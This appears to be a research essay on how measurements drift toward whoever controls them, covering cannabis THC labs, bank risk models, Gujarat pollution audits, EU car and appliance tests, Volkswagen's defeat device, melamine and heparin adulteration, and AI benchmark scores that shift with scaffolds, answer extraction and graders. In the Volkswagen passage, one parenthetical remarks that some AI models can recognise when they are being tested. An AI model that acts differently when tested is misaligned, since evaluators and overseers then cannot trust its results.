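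Nick Jikomes and Michael Zoorob studied Washington State's records in *The Cannabinoid Content of Legal Cannabis in Washington State Varies Systematically Across Testing Facilities and Popular Consumer Products* (2018). They found that some laboratories consistently reported more THC than others, even after they adjusted for other likely explanations. The laboratories had no common testing procedure, so they may have used methods with different biases. Even if the differences were honest, a grower could benefit by sending every sample to the laboratory that reported the most THC.

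In 2021, Zoorob found that the number of products in Washington and Nevada jumped at 20% THC, a round number that appeals to buyers. Differences in method cannot easily explain this jump. A method that reads 10% high turns 15% into 16.5% and 20% into 22%, so it shifts all the results smoothly rather than piling them up just above 20%. The jump suggests that someone repeated tests, picked favourable samples or adjusted results until they reached 20%.

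Anna Schwabe and colleagues tested the labels directly in *Uncomfortably high* (2023). They bought 23 samples of cannabis flower from 10 shops in Colorado and measured them all the same way. The samples averaged about 15% THC, while the ranges on the labels averaged about 20 to 24%. About 70% of the samples were more than 15% below the lowest figure on their label. The study was small, THC breaks down in storage, and one bud may differ from the rest of its batch. These problems could explain some of the difference, but random variation between buds should produce samples above their labels as well as below them.

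California tried to solve the problem by mandating a standard method. A 2021 law required the state's cannabis regulator to establish a test for cannabinoids, the family of compounds that includes THC. Since January 2024, laboratories have had to use it for dried flower and for pre-rolled joints without added concentrates. The method uses liquid chromatography and specifies how to prepare the sample, so a laboratory can no longer justify a high reading by citing its own procedure.

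The standard method did not change who chooses and pays the laboratory. Later in 2024, two laboratories, Anresco and Infinite Chemical Analysis, sued a group of competitors, alleging that they had inflated THC results and taken the plaintiffs' customers. Both plaintiffs had a commercial interest in the claim, but if they are right, some laboratories inflated results even after they could no longer choose their method.

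Researchers could test convincingly whether the reform worked by retesting products from shops before and after January 2024 and checking whether the gap between labelled and actual content had narrowed. A fall in the average labelled content would not be enough, since growers might also have changed their plants or products. Researchers could also follow individual growers. If a grower switches laboratories after a low result and gets a higher one for similar plants, that is much better evidence of laboratory shopping than a difference between laboratories' averages.

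### Banks that estimate their own risks

Bank regulation comes closest to a test of free choice, because regulators let some banks design their own measurement. A bank must fund part of its lending with its owners' money, called capital, to absorb losses. Capital is expensive, so banks usually prefer to hold less. Under the Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, a bank could use fixed risk weights or, with its supervisor's approval, its own model of how likely each borrower was to default.

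A small change in the estimate changes the result considerably. The next table applies the Basel II formula to a €1 million company loan, assuming the bank would lose 45% of the money in a default and the loan has an effective maturity of two and a half years.

| Estimated chance of default within a year | Capital required |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | About €56,000 |
| 1.0% | About €74,000 |
| 1.5% | About €84,000 |
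| 2.0% | About €92,000 |

Under the fixed weights, the same loan to a company without a credit rating would need €80,000 of capital. A bank that estimates a 1.0% probability of default when the true figure is 1.5% holds about €10,000 less capital per loan, and a supervisor would need many loans and several years of defaults to notice the error.

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied the German change. Banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under a bank's model with loans still under the fixed weights. They concluded that banks systematically understated risk, and did so more when they had more to gain. In a 2016 version of the study, the models understated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the models defaulted more often than loans under the fixed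 weights, even though the models assigned them lower risk weights.

Banks also charged higher interest on the loans made under the models, which suggests they knew those loans were riskier than the regulatory estimates implied. This makes the low estimates hard to explain as an honest mistake.

The financial crisis began soon after the change, so a model built on calmer years would have underestimated defaults even if nobody had tried to bias it. The study's comparison with loans under fixed weights deals with much of this problem, because the crisis affected those loans too. But banks planned the order in which they moved their loans, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

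In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), Matthew Plosser and João Santos compared different banks' risk estimates for the same borrowers, using large US loans that several banks had made jointly. Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates. Differences in skill or modelling style could explain why banks disagree, but they do not readily explain why estimates were lower at banks with a greater need for capital.

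### The Gujarat trial

The only randomised experiment among these cases was about auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their pollution and report to the regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for some plants, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

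Researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new auditing system for two years, while the other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Under the new system, the regulator's partners assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of these auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. Engineers also took measurements at a sample of plants from each group to check how honest both groups of auditors were.

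Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while the engineers' measurements put the share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings lay just below the limit. A method with a constant bias would not produce that cluster, or the one at 20% THC in cannabis. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report a non-compliant plant as compliant. The plants they audited also cut their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to receive accurate figures.

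The trial varied who chose and paid the auditor, not the measurement method, so it cannot show that plants pick favourable methods or that naming a method would stop them. The reform also combined several changes, so the main result does not show how much of the effect came from random assignment, the fixed fee or the repeat measurements. Gujarat's auditors may also have been easier to corrupt than laboratories elsewhere.

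Auditors in the trial misreported pollution on a large scale without relying on a choice of test methods, and they reported much more honestly once their income no longer depended on pleasing the plant. If California's laboratories face similar incentives, requiring a standard cannabinoid method will probably achieve less than assigning laboratories at random and retesting their samples.

### How strong the evidence is

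There is strong evidence from several countries and industries that measurements drift in favour of whoever controls them. The Gujarat trial establishes cause and effect for one form of control. In the European changeover, the apparent bias changed direction when the incentive did.

There is weaker evidence that free choice of method is itself the cause. The best evidence comes from the bank studies, because the banks designed their own models and their errors were in line with their incentives. But a bank can understate risk either by choosing a favourable model or by feeding poor data into a sound one, and the studies do not fully separate the two. In the cannabis market, differences between methods are mixed together with selective testing and fraud. Mitsubishi's own method made little measurable difference, and Suzuki's did not inflate its figures.

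None of these cases shows how common the behaviour is. Researchers and regulators tend to look where they suspect a problem, and a firm that picks a slightly favourable lawful method leaves little trace. A regulator could measure the effect by splitting samples between the firm's chosen laboratory and one picked at random. If the firm's laboratory reported more favourable results only when the firm could also choose the method, free choice of method would be the likely cause. If the gap were just as large when both laboratories had to use the same method, the regulator would do better to change who selects and pays the laboratory.

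## Do prescribed tests stop manipulation, and do they measure the right thing?

When a test is prescribed, the firm can't choose the method, but it usually still prepares the product and often runs the test itself. Its engineers also know the test procedure long beforehand, so they can design the product to do well in it. Even a test that nobody manipulates can mislead if it doesn't measure what the law is meant to control. European cars provide the best evidence on both problems, because researchers can compare the official figures with fuel records from millions of cars on the road.

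### Europe's old and new car tests

Before the WLTP, the EU accepted only NEDC results, yet the gap between official and real-world CO2 emissions kept growing. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values*, put the gap at 4% for cars registered in 2001 and about 37% for cars registered in 2016. A car with an official figure of 120 grams per kilometre would have emitted about 125 grams on the road if registered in 2001 and 164 if registered in 2016. All three researchers work for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation.

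The WLTP cut the gap. For cars registered in 2018, the average gap was 30% against NEDC values and about 8% against WLTP values. Drivers did not change their habits within that year, so nearly all of the difference must come from the new test.

These figures come from Spritmonitor, a German website where drivers log their mileage and the fuel they buy. Since 2021, new cars in the EU have had to carry a device that records fuel use and distance, which provides a second source. Díaz and colleagues analysed these on-board records for about 8 million cars.

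| Type of car | Source | Gap, cars registered in 2021 | Gap, cars registered in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol, diesel and ordinary hybrid | Spritmonitor | About 11% | 12% |
| Petrol, diesel and ordinary hybrid | On-board records | 18% | 19% |
| Plug-in hybrid | On-board records | 265% | 401% |

The two sources differ by 5 to 7 percentage points for ordinary cars, probably because Spritmonitor's users mostly drive their own cars. Company cars make up around 60% of new registrations in Europe, and their drivers have less reason to save fuel when an employer pays for it. Both sources show the gap growing by about 1.5 points between 2021 and 2023, although the Spritmonitor gap stopped growing in 2024. The on-board figure for 2023 is less certain than the earlier ones because the records cover only 13% of that year's cars.

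Carmakers may have learned to exploit the WLTP, but some of the growth in the real-world gap since 2018 could come from inflated WLTP values that they appear to have declared around that time, which would have made the gap look smaller then. If the values behind the 8% figure were too high by 4.5%, the average Commission staff found, the gap against measured values would have been about 13%, close to the latest Spritmonitor figure.

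### The tolerances in the old test

Carmakers could not choose their test procedure under the NEDC, but they had plenty of choice in how to carry it out. *From laboratory to road* (Tietge, Zacharof and colleagues, 2015) combined data on almost 600,000 cars from eleven sources and found a 40% gap between laboratory and on-road figures in 2014. It also reported estimates of the gap's causes.

| Cause | Share of the 2014 gap | Examples |
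|---|---|---|
| Flexibility in the test on rollers | More than half | Battery charge, special driving techniques, parts that differ from those in production cars |
| Flexibility in the coastdown | About a quarter | Choice and preparation of tyres, choice of track, weather |
| Technology that saves more fuel in the test than on the road | About a tenth | Stop-start systems, hybrid engines |
| Equipment that the test ignores or only partly counts | About a tenth | Air conditioning |

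About three quarters of the gap appears to have come from freedom that the prescribed procedure left to the carmaker, though the shares are approximate because they rest partly on expert judgement. Carmakers hardly used the flexibility in the coastdown in 2002. They came to rely on it as pressure to report low carbon dioxide figures grew, particularly after the EU introduced mandatory targets in 2009.

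Carmakers generally replied that they had followed the legal procedure and that no laboratory test could predict what every driver would use. Many of the techniques were lawful, and driving style does affect consumption, but driving style does not explain why the gap grew. Spritmonitor's users can describe their driving as economical, balanced or speedy, and the gap widened in all three groups. By 2014, even the economical drivers' cars emitted 29% more than the official figure. The Spanish website km77.com always used the same driver, on a route that hardly changed, with the air conditioning off. The gap it measured still rose from 37% in 2010 to 47% in 2014.

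Another possible explanation is that a constant difference in grams becomes a larger percentage as the official figure falls. Tietge and colleagues calculated that this would have raised the Spritmonitor gap from 8% in 2001 to only 12% in 2014, when the actual gap was 37%.

They also expected carmakers to find new loopholes in the WLTP. They reported a forecast that the gap would be about 23% in 2020 and 31% in 2025, compared with 49% in 2020 if the NEDC had stayed in use. For ordinary cars, the gap under the WLTP has so far been smaller than forecast, even in the less favourable on-board data.

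### Why plug-in hybrids emit five times their official value

A plug-in hybrid can run on a battery charged from the mains or on a petrol or diesel engine. The laboratory measures its emissions in both modes and then combines them using a utility factor, which is the share of driving that the rules assume takes place in battery mode:

official CO₂ = utility factor × CO₂ in battery mode + (1 − utility factor) × CO₂ in engine mode

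Suppose a car emits nothing in battery mode and 160 grams per kilometre in engine mode. With a utility factor of 85%, its official value is 24 grams. If its owner drives only 30% of the distance on electricity, it emits 112 grams, nearly five times as much. This error comes from the assumed share of electric driving, so it can occur even when both laboratory measurements are accurate.

Owners charge their plug-in hybrids much less than the rules assume. Plötz, Gnann and colleagues, in *Regulatory adjustments needed for plug-in hybrid vehicles in Europe*, put the electric share of driving at 27 to 31%. The trade publication newmobility.news, drawing on ICCT's work, gives two further causes: the engine often runs during supposedly electric driving, and having two drive systems makes the car heavy.

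The gap has kept growing in newer data. In a September 2026 release, *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, the campaign group Transport & Environment reported that plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 averaged 138 grams on the road against 28 in the test, and those registered in 2024 averaged 145 against 24. Most of the increase in the percentage gap comes from the lower official value. If road emissions had stayed at 138 grams, the fall in the official value from 28 to 24 would still have raised the gap from about 390% to 475%. The utility factor rises with a car's electric range, so a bigger battery lowers the official value whether or not the owner plugs the car in.

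Plug-in hybrids still emit less than ordinary cars on average. *Towards zero CO2 emissions* (2025), a study from the European Commission's research centre, estimated road emissions at 131 grams for petrol plug-in hybrids and 166 for ordinary petrol cars. That is a reduction of about a fifth, compared with more than three quarters in the official values.

### Correcting the official values with data from the road

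The EU already has the data to correct the utility factor, the share of driving assumed to be electric. The European Environment Agency publishes the on-board records, and its latest dataset covers about 9 million cars registered between 2021 and 2024. The Commission lowered the factor in 2025 and planned to lower it again for newly approved models from 29 November 2026. The carmakers' industry group, ACEA, lobbied to cancel the second change.

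On 28 November, one day before the change was due, the Commission proposed to postpone it until January 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres. *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026), a Reuters story reprinted by Tuoi Tre News, reports that the freeze would apply retroactively from 29 November and that member states or the European Parliament could still object. The blogger LeRaffl gives 8 December as the date of a vote by a committee on motor vehicles (*Good on Paper*, 2026). The Commission intends to update the factor regularly using road data, starting in 2030.

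The Commission argues that the delay gives carmakers time to invest in better plug-in hybrids and rewards longer electric ranges. In May, Massimiliano Salini (2026) had called for a freeze in *Draft report on the proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament*, arguing that the tighter factor would raise official emissions significantly and make carmakers' targets harder to meet, and that the rules should be stable. These are reasons to give carmakers more time, but they do not show that the current factor is accurate. A legislator could give the same relief openly by raising the target.

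A lot of money depends on the factor. A carmaker that misses its fleet target pays €95 per excess gram for every car it registers. If a tenth of its cars are plug-in hybrids, counting them at 145 grams instead of 24 would raise its average by about 12 grams. A carmaker already at its target would then owe roughly €1,150 per car registered. The planned update might not have gone that far, but the potential cost helps explain why the factor attracts so much lobbying.

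A second planned correction would cover all cars with a combustion engine. EU law requires the Commission to assess, by 2026, a mechanism that would adjust each manufacturer's results from 2030 onward for growth in its real-world gap. ICCT wants the adjustments to start in 2027. The Commission had not yet released its methodology when Díaz and colleagues published their report in June 2026.

Suppose a carmaker has a target of 100 grams and a gap of 18%, so its cars may emit 118 grams on the road. If the gap grows to 24%, the same target allows 124 grams. Lowering the target to about 95 would bring road emissions back to 118. The carmaker would then gain nothing from a trick that improves only the laboratory result, because its target would become stricter. However, the mechanism would leave the original 18% gap in place, and it could penalise a carmaker just because its customers had begun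 to drive faster or charge their cars less often.

On-board monitoring also depends partly on the firms it is meant to check. Manufacturers must show that the devices are accurate, and they collected all the data in the first years. Member states also began collecting data in 2023, and 22 of them contributed to the latest dataset. Collecting data independently of manufacturers makes selective reporting easier to detect, but only if someone compares the two sets of data.

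### Household appliances prepared for the test

EU rules on energy efficiency also prescribe tests for household appliances. From 2018 to 2021, a project called ANTICSS looked for products that did better in these tests than in ordinary use. Its final report, Oeko-Institut's *Closing all roads to circumvention of EU Ecodesign and energy labelling legislation* (2021), describes tests of 24 models in eight product categories. Six models showed some form of circumvention. The project classed one case as clear and the other five as borderline, meaning that the favourable result could also occur in a home, but only rarely or in theory. The project chose models that already looked suspicious, so six in 24 is not an estimate for the whole market.

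A product designed to game the official test will pass it, so repeating that test will not expose the manipulation. The ANTICSS laboratories instead changed one test condition slightly and looked for an unexplained change in the result.

The clear case was a dishwasher whose manufacturer had written special instructions for laboratories. The standard required laboratories to follow the manufacturer's instructions, so they had to take out the third rack, split the cutlery basket and move other fittings. With these changes the machine held its declared 16 place settings, but as delivered to a customer it held only 12.

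| | Prepared as the manufacturer instructed | As delivered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place settings | 16 | 12 | −25% |
| Energy per place setting (watt-hours) | 47.2 | 60.9 | +29% |
| Water per place setting (litres) | 0.68 | 0.91 | +34% |

Laboratories need some instructions from manufacturers, for example to set up a machine safely. But a standard that requires them to follow all of the manufacturer's instructions gives the manufacturer control over part of the test. One oven's user manual included a yoghurt recipe that required removing the shelf supports. Because of that recipe, the supports counted as inessential, and the laboratory had to take them out before measuring the oven's volume. The oven measured 71 litres without them and 62 litres with them. The project classed this case as borderline because an owner might conceivably use the recipe.

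A washing machine with a capacity of 10 kilograms used the least energy when roughly full or half full, the only loads at which the standard required testing.

| Load (kg) | Energy used at 60°C (kWh) | Part of the official test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | No |
| 4 | 0.63 | No |
| 5 | 0.55 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.95 | No |
| 6.5 | 0.92 | No |
| 8 | 0.88 | No |
| 10 | 0.81 | Yes |

One extra kilogram of washing raised energy use by 73%. The machine may have had a sensor that detected the official load, or its designers may have tuned it to work best at those two weights for every user. The energy figures fit both explanations, so the project classed the machine as borderline.

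EU ecodesign rules issued since 2019 prohibit products that detect a test and automatically change their behaviour. This would cover a washing machine that used a sensor to do so, but not a dishwasher whose capacity changed because a technician followed written instructions. Oeko-Institut recommended extending the ban to such instructions. It also recommended specifying in law when inspectors may use modified tests, to give firms fair notice. The project had not shown that its modified tests were repeatable enough for enforcement.

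### Volkswagen's defeat device

The ANTICSS project began in response to the Volkswagen scandal. Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, and the law limited these emissions as measured in a laboratory test. Volkswagen installed software that recognised the test from signals such as speed, steering-wheel position and running time. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and weakened them on the road. In September 2015, the EPA reported road emissions of up to 40 times the US limit. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

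The prescribed test made this possible, because the software could look for a fixed and public pattern. Researchers at West Virginia University had uncovered the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. A more precise laboratory test would have confirmed that the cars were clean. (Some AI models can also recognise when someone is testing them.)

### Milk that passed a protein test

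A test is easiest to manipulate when it measures a substitute for the quantity that matters. Dairies traditionally estimate protein in milk by the Kjeldahl method, in which a chemist breaks down a sample with hot acid, measures the nitrogen released and multiplies by 6.38. This works for normal milk because nearly all its nitrogen is in protein. But the method does not distinguish nitrogen in protein from nitrogen in other compounds.

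Melamine, an industrial chemical used in plastics, is two thirds nitrogen by weight, so one gram of it looks like about 4.3 grams of milk protein. If a dealer adds a litre of water to every four litres of milk, the protein falls from 3.2% to about 2.6%. Adding about 1.5 grams of melamine per litre would bring the apparent protein back to 3.2%.

In 2008, Chinese authorities found that suppliers had done this on a large scale. Melamine can form kidney stones, and about 300,000 infants became ill after drinking contaminated formula. The government attributed six deaths to the contamination. Officials had some warning, since melamine in wheat gluten had poisoned pets in North America the year before.

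Neither choosing one official method nor making the nitrogen test more precise could have prevented this, because every competent laboratory would have obtained much the same misleading figure. The rule treated protein as a method-defined measurand, nitrogen multiplied by a constant, but parents and doctors cared about actual protein.

A better procedure uses acid to make the proteins clump together, filters them out and measures only their nitrogen. Melamine mostly stays in the liquid, so the test no longer counts most of it as protein. The extra step adds time and expense, which matters to a dairy that tests every delivery. Regulators also set limits for melamine itself, but those limits don't cover other nitrogen-rich chemicals that somebody might add.

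### Heparin that passed the pharmacopoeia's tests

Manufacturers make the blood thinner heparin from pig intestines. In early 2008, some American patients who received it suffered severe allergic-type reactions and sudden drops in blood pressure. The FDA received reports of 81 deaths among patients with such symptoms, although it could not establish that heparin had caused each one.

The contaminated heparin had passed the official tests. The US pharmacopoeia's potency assay measured how well a sample stopped sheep plasma from clotting. Somebody in the supply chain in China had apparently mixed in oversulfated chondroitin sulphate, a much cheaper substance derived from animal cartilage. It also slows clotting, so the adulterated product still appeared strong enough, and no other required test was designed to find this contaminant.

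Chemists identified the heparin contaminant with nuclear magnetic resonance, which reveals a molecule's structure, and capillary electrophoresis, which separates molecules by how they move in an electric field. USP added both techniques to the official standard in June 2008. In October 2009, it replaced the potency assay and adopted the international heparin unit. This made each unit about 10% less potent than before, and FDA warned doctors that some patients might need a larger dose.

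The pharmacopoeia's approach had worked for decades because the tests only had to catch ordinary variation and accidental impurities. Once people tried to cheat, publishing the test became a disadvantage because counterfeiters could see exactly which properties to imitate. Keeping the test secret would have solved that problem but left honest manufacturers unable to check their own product. Unannounced additional tests by regulators avoid both difficulties, but they leave manufacturers with somewhat less certainty.

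### Dyson and the empty vacuum cleaner

In September 2014, the EU introduced an energy label for vacuum cleaners, based on tests with an empty bag or dust container. Dyson, which makes bagless cleaners, objected that people use vacuum cleaners with dust in them. As a bag fills, it can restrict airflow, so the machine loses suction or needs more power to maintain it. Dyson had a commercial interest in the objection, because it advertised that its own cleaners did not lose suction.

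The Commission defended testing with an empty container as repeatable. A procedure for testing with a loaded container already existed, but laboratories had not yet shown in comparison trials that they could all get the same result from it. Dust varies in weight, moisture and grain size, and it settles differently each time.

The EU's General Court rejected Dyson's challenge in 2015. On appeal in 2017, the Court of Justice found errors in that judgment and sent the case back. In November 2018, the General Court annulled the labelling regulation because it required vacuum cleaners to be tested with an empty container. The parent law required labels to show energy consumption during use, and the court held that this meant testing in conditions as close as possible to actual use. The labels disappeared from shops in January 2019.

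Dyson then sought about €176 million in damages. The General Court dismissed the claim in December 2021, and the Court of Justice upheld that decision in January 2024. An EU institution has to pay damages only if its breach of the law is sufficiently serious. The judges accepted that the Commission had reason to doubt whether the loaded test was reproducible, so they found that its unlawful choice of the empty test was not a sufficiently serious breach.

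Under these rulings, a regulator may not use an unrealistic test when the law requires a realistic one, but it will not have to compensate firms if it chose the unrealistic test because it doubted the alternative. Dyson won the legal argument but received no compensation. Shoppers lost the flawed label before a replacement was ready.

### Repeatability against realism

Regulators want a test to be repeatable, so that firms can predict the result and courts can rely on it, and realistic, so that the result reflects actual use. These aims conflict because actual use varies. Fixing the temperature, load and speed makes results more consistent, but it also gives designers a narrower range of conditions to design for.

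Suppose car A uses 5.0 litres of fuel per 100 kilometres on the road and car B uses 5.5. A road test has no bias, but its standard deviation is 10% because traffic and weather vary. If each car is tested once, the road test will put them in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. A laboratory test with a standard deviation of 1% will almost always get the order right if it reads both cars low by the same proportion, but it will understate how much fuel they use.

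But the proportions often differ. On-board records for 2021 to 2023 show an average gap of 9% for Toyota and 26% for Renault, excluding plug-in hybrids. If car A had Toyota's gap and car B had Renault's, their official figures would be about 4.6 and 4.4 litres, and the laboratory test would rank the car that uses more fuel as the more economical one nearly every time. Some of the difference between the two makes probably comes from who buys the cars and where they drive them, so the difference does not show that Renault manipulated its tests. It does weaken the argument that a common test at least treats every firm alike.

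Averaging can make a realistic measurement repeatable. If individual owners' figures have a standard deviation of 10%, the average of a thousand has a standard deviation of only about 0.3%. This is the main advantage of on-board monitoring, but it works only after people have bought the cars. A regulator that has to approve a model before sale still needs a laboratory test, which it can later correct.

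Europe has also added a road test for nitrogen oxides, using portable equipment similar to what researchers used to expose Volkswagen. The road test is more realistic than the laboratory test but has a larger tolerance. When it took effect in 2017, new diesel models could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, or 168 milligrams per kilometre instead of 80. Even with that allowance, the test would have caught a car emitting 40 times the limit. The EU has since reduced the allowance.

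For appliances, an inspector could choose some of the test conditions at random. The washing machine in the ANTICSS project used an average of 0.68 kilowatt-hours at the two official loads and 0.81 at the five others, even though the other loads were lighter on average. If manufacturers knew an inspector might pick any load, they would have to make the machine efficient across the whole range. But results would vary more between tests, and the rule would need a published range of conditions and a suitable tolerance to be fair.

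### What the car mandates achieved

The official test gave the EU a single scale for setting targets, and carmakers responded to it. Average official emissions of new cars fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023. Díaz and colleagues estimate that road emissions fell by 15%, mostly because more people bought battery-electric cars. Among cars with a combustion engine, official emissions fell by 16% and estimated road emissions by only 1%.

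That last comparison probably understates the fall in road emissions. The 2018 estimate uses the Spritmonitor gap, while the 2023 estimate uses on-board records, which give higher emissions for the same type of car. If the two sources differed by 5 to 7 points in 2018 as well, road emissions from cars with an engine fell by about 5 or 6%, which is still only about a third of the official reduction. Plug-in hybrids account for much of the rest. They made up roughly a tenth of these cars in 2023, and counting them at 28 grams would by itself explain nearly half of the official fall.

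The mandate therefore worked best where carmakers could least easily improve the test result without improving the car. A battery-electric car has no exhaust emissions in the laboratory or on the road, so selling more of them reduced both figures. With a plug-in hybrid, the reduction on the road depended on how often the owner charged it, but the carmaker received full credit even if the owner never did.

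## How far AI test results depend on choices the developer makes

The official vehicle test prescribes a speed for every second of the drive. An AI benchmark usually fixes the questions and the correct answers, and leaves most other decisions to whoever runs it, often the model's developer. Some of these decisions hardly affect the score, while others can raise it from 0% to 80%.

### The choices in one evaluation

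Suppose a developer wants to report how well a new model repairs software and picks SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from open-source projects. The model receives the code and a description of the bug, and its repair counts as correct if the project's tests then pass. The developer still has to decide which problems to include, how to word the prompt, which scaffold to use, how many attempts to allow and how much computing power to allow. It also has to decide how to find the answer in the model's output, who or what grades it, and how to combine the grades into one score.

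Leaving out a few problems usually has a small effect. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests of AI models, reports in *Why benchmarking is hard* that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems because of infrastructure trouble. A model that solved 334 of the 477 would score 70%. On all 500, it would score between 66.8% and 71.4%, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved.

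Prompt wording also matters little on some tests. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice science questions, and four widely used testing programs each present them with different instructions or settings. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the randomness setting for one OpenAI model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance alone could explain with so few questions.

The scaffold, or harness, which gives the model its tools and memory, can matter much more. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected cases in which the same model scored very differently under two scaffolds.

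| Model and coding benchmark | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Pro | 45.9% (standard scaffold) | 55.4% (Claude Code, from the model's developer) |
| Grok 4, SWE-bench Verified | 58.6% (SWE-agent) | 72–75% (scaffold from the model's developer) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, SWE-bench Verified Mini | 34% (general-purpose scaffold) | 68% (SWE-Agent) |
| GPT-5, SWE-bench Verified Mini | 12% (general-purpose scaffold) | 46% (SWE-Agent) |

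Under the standard scaffold, the six leading models on SWE-bench Pro scored within 4.9 points of each other. Changing the scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.5's score by about twice that much.

Zhang and colleagues were arguing a position, and their cases are not a random sample. Later comparisons of coding scaffolds mostly find smaller effects. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) measured differences of 0 to 8 points between scaffolds for the same model. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compared three models under three scaffolds. Two of the models scored nearly the same under each scaffold, and the third lost 5.8 to 7.5 points under one of them.

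In the same comparison, the scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in whether a run solved its task, and the model explained 2.7%. Both shares are small because task difficulty and chance account for most of the remaining variance. If about half of all runs succeed, the standard deviation in success rate is about 3 percentage points between scaffolds and 8 between models. A 3-point difference is enough to reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores.

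Scaffolds seem to matter more for some other kinds of work. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how closely model rankings agree when the scaffold changes, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The score was 0.852 on a benchmark about reproducing published research and 0.151 on one about using websites, though the second estimate is very uncertain. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a preregistered study by Starace in which changing the scaffold moved one model's score by up to 28 points on GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants.

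The number of attempts affects the score even when nothing else changes. In a small test described in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 11 of 15 customer-service tasks, and 13 in an identical rerun. Changing the scaffold in that test shifted the result by at most four tasks, so chance could have produced much of that difference. A developer can raise the score far more by counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. A model with a 40% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt would solve it at least once in five attempts 92% of the time.

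A larger computing budget does not always raise the score. Vats and Golev found that one scaffold could use up to 40 times as many tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) per solved task as another. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), a comparison of 66 combinations of model and scaffold, also reports that spending more does not reliably improve the result. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the typical failed run was 1.6 to 2 times as long as the typical successful one, so part of a large budget goes to runs that fail anyway.

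Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, points out that a strict memory limit can stop a run during a brief spike in memory use, even if the run would otherwise have succeeded. It tested a model under six allocations of computing resources to measure such effects. Scores can also depend on the interface used to access the model. According to Epoch AI, the developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service benchmark between its own interface and the standard one.

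### An audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks

The largest measured effects come from the steps between the model's output and the final score. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions and ran ten models on them in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026). Where they could, they changed only one step at a time. For changes to extraction or scoring, they regraded stored outputs, so the model's answers were identical in both conditions.

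On one benchmark, the model Primus-Merged scored 0.3% under exact match and 80.0% under prefix match. Exact match requires the whole output to equal the correct answer, such as "B". Prefix match requires only that the output begin with it, so "B, because the port is open" would also count. The benchmark's reported results included both measures and a third, with none identified as official.

| Choice | Model | Score with one option | Score with the other |
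|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction rule | Primus-Merged | 0.3% (exact match) | 80.0% (prefix match) |
| Treatment of unreadable answers | Gemma-4 | 0.2% (counted as wrong) | 100% (left out) |
| Maximum length of output | GPT-5.4 | 0.3% (5 tokens) | 81.4% (16 tokens) |
| Scoring method | Gemma-4 | 45.7% (written answer) | 86.6% (most probable option) |
| Scoring method | Qwen3.6 | 85.9% (written answer) | 59.2% (most probable option) |

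Gemma-4 scored 100% on a task with 1,000 questions because the grading program could read only two of its answers, both correct, and the scoring rule ignored the other 998. When Berriche and colleagues reran the task with consistent settings, the model scored 70.9%. GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% because the service that hosted it rejected any request for fewer than 16 tokens, and the grading program found a few correct letters by accident in the error messages.

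Developers have more room for deliberate choice in the last two rows, because both scoring methods are defensible. One is based on the answer the model writes, and the other on the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. Qwen3.6 leads by 40 points under the first method, while Gemma-4 leads by 27 under the second. Each developer could choose the method that favours its own model and still describe that method accurately.

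Most effects were much smaller than the largest ones. Eight of the ten models scored differently depending on the rule used to extract their answers, but the median gap was 1.3 points. On one task, changing how the prompt asked for reasoning or examples moved scores by up to 40 points, with a median of 7. The scoring program for that task read only the final line of a response, so a model could identify the right answers in its reasoning and get no credit for them.

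Using consistent settings across the benchmarks also changed the rankings. Nine of the ten models rose or fell by at least three places on at least one benchmark. On one benchmark, all four models built for cybersecurity fell by three to seven places. Buyers who choose such a model for its ranking may therefore be relying partly on how it was tested. The consistent settings also involve debatable choices, including the use of a language model as the judge, and the audit covers only cybersecurity.

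A developer would probably notice if its own flagship model scored 0.3%, look for the fault and fix it. It has less reason to investigate when a rival's model scores badly. Even an honest developer could therefore publish a biased comparison by correcting more of the errors that lower its own model's score.

### Changing the grader

A program can check a multiple-choice answer, but deciding whether a reply to a harmful request is unsafe takes a grader that can judge it, often another language model with written instructions. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated the effect of the grader from that of the prompts. They paired the prompts of each of five harm benchmarks with the grader of each, and tested 13 open models on all 25 combinations. Each model answered each prompt once, and every grader judged that same answer.

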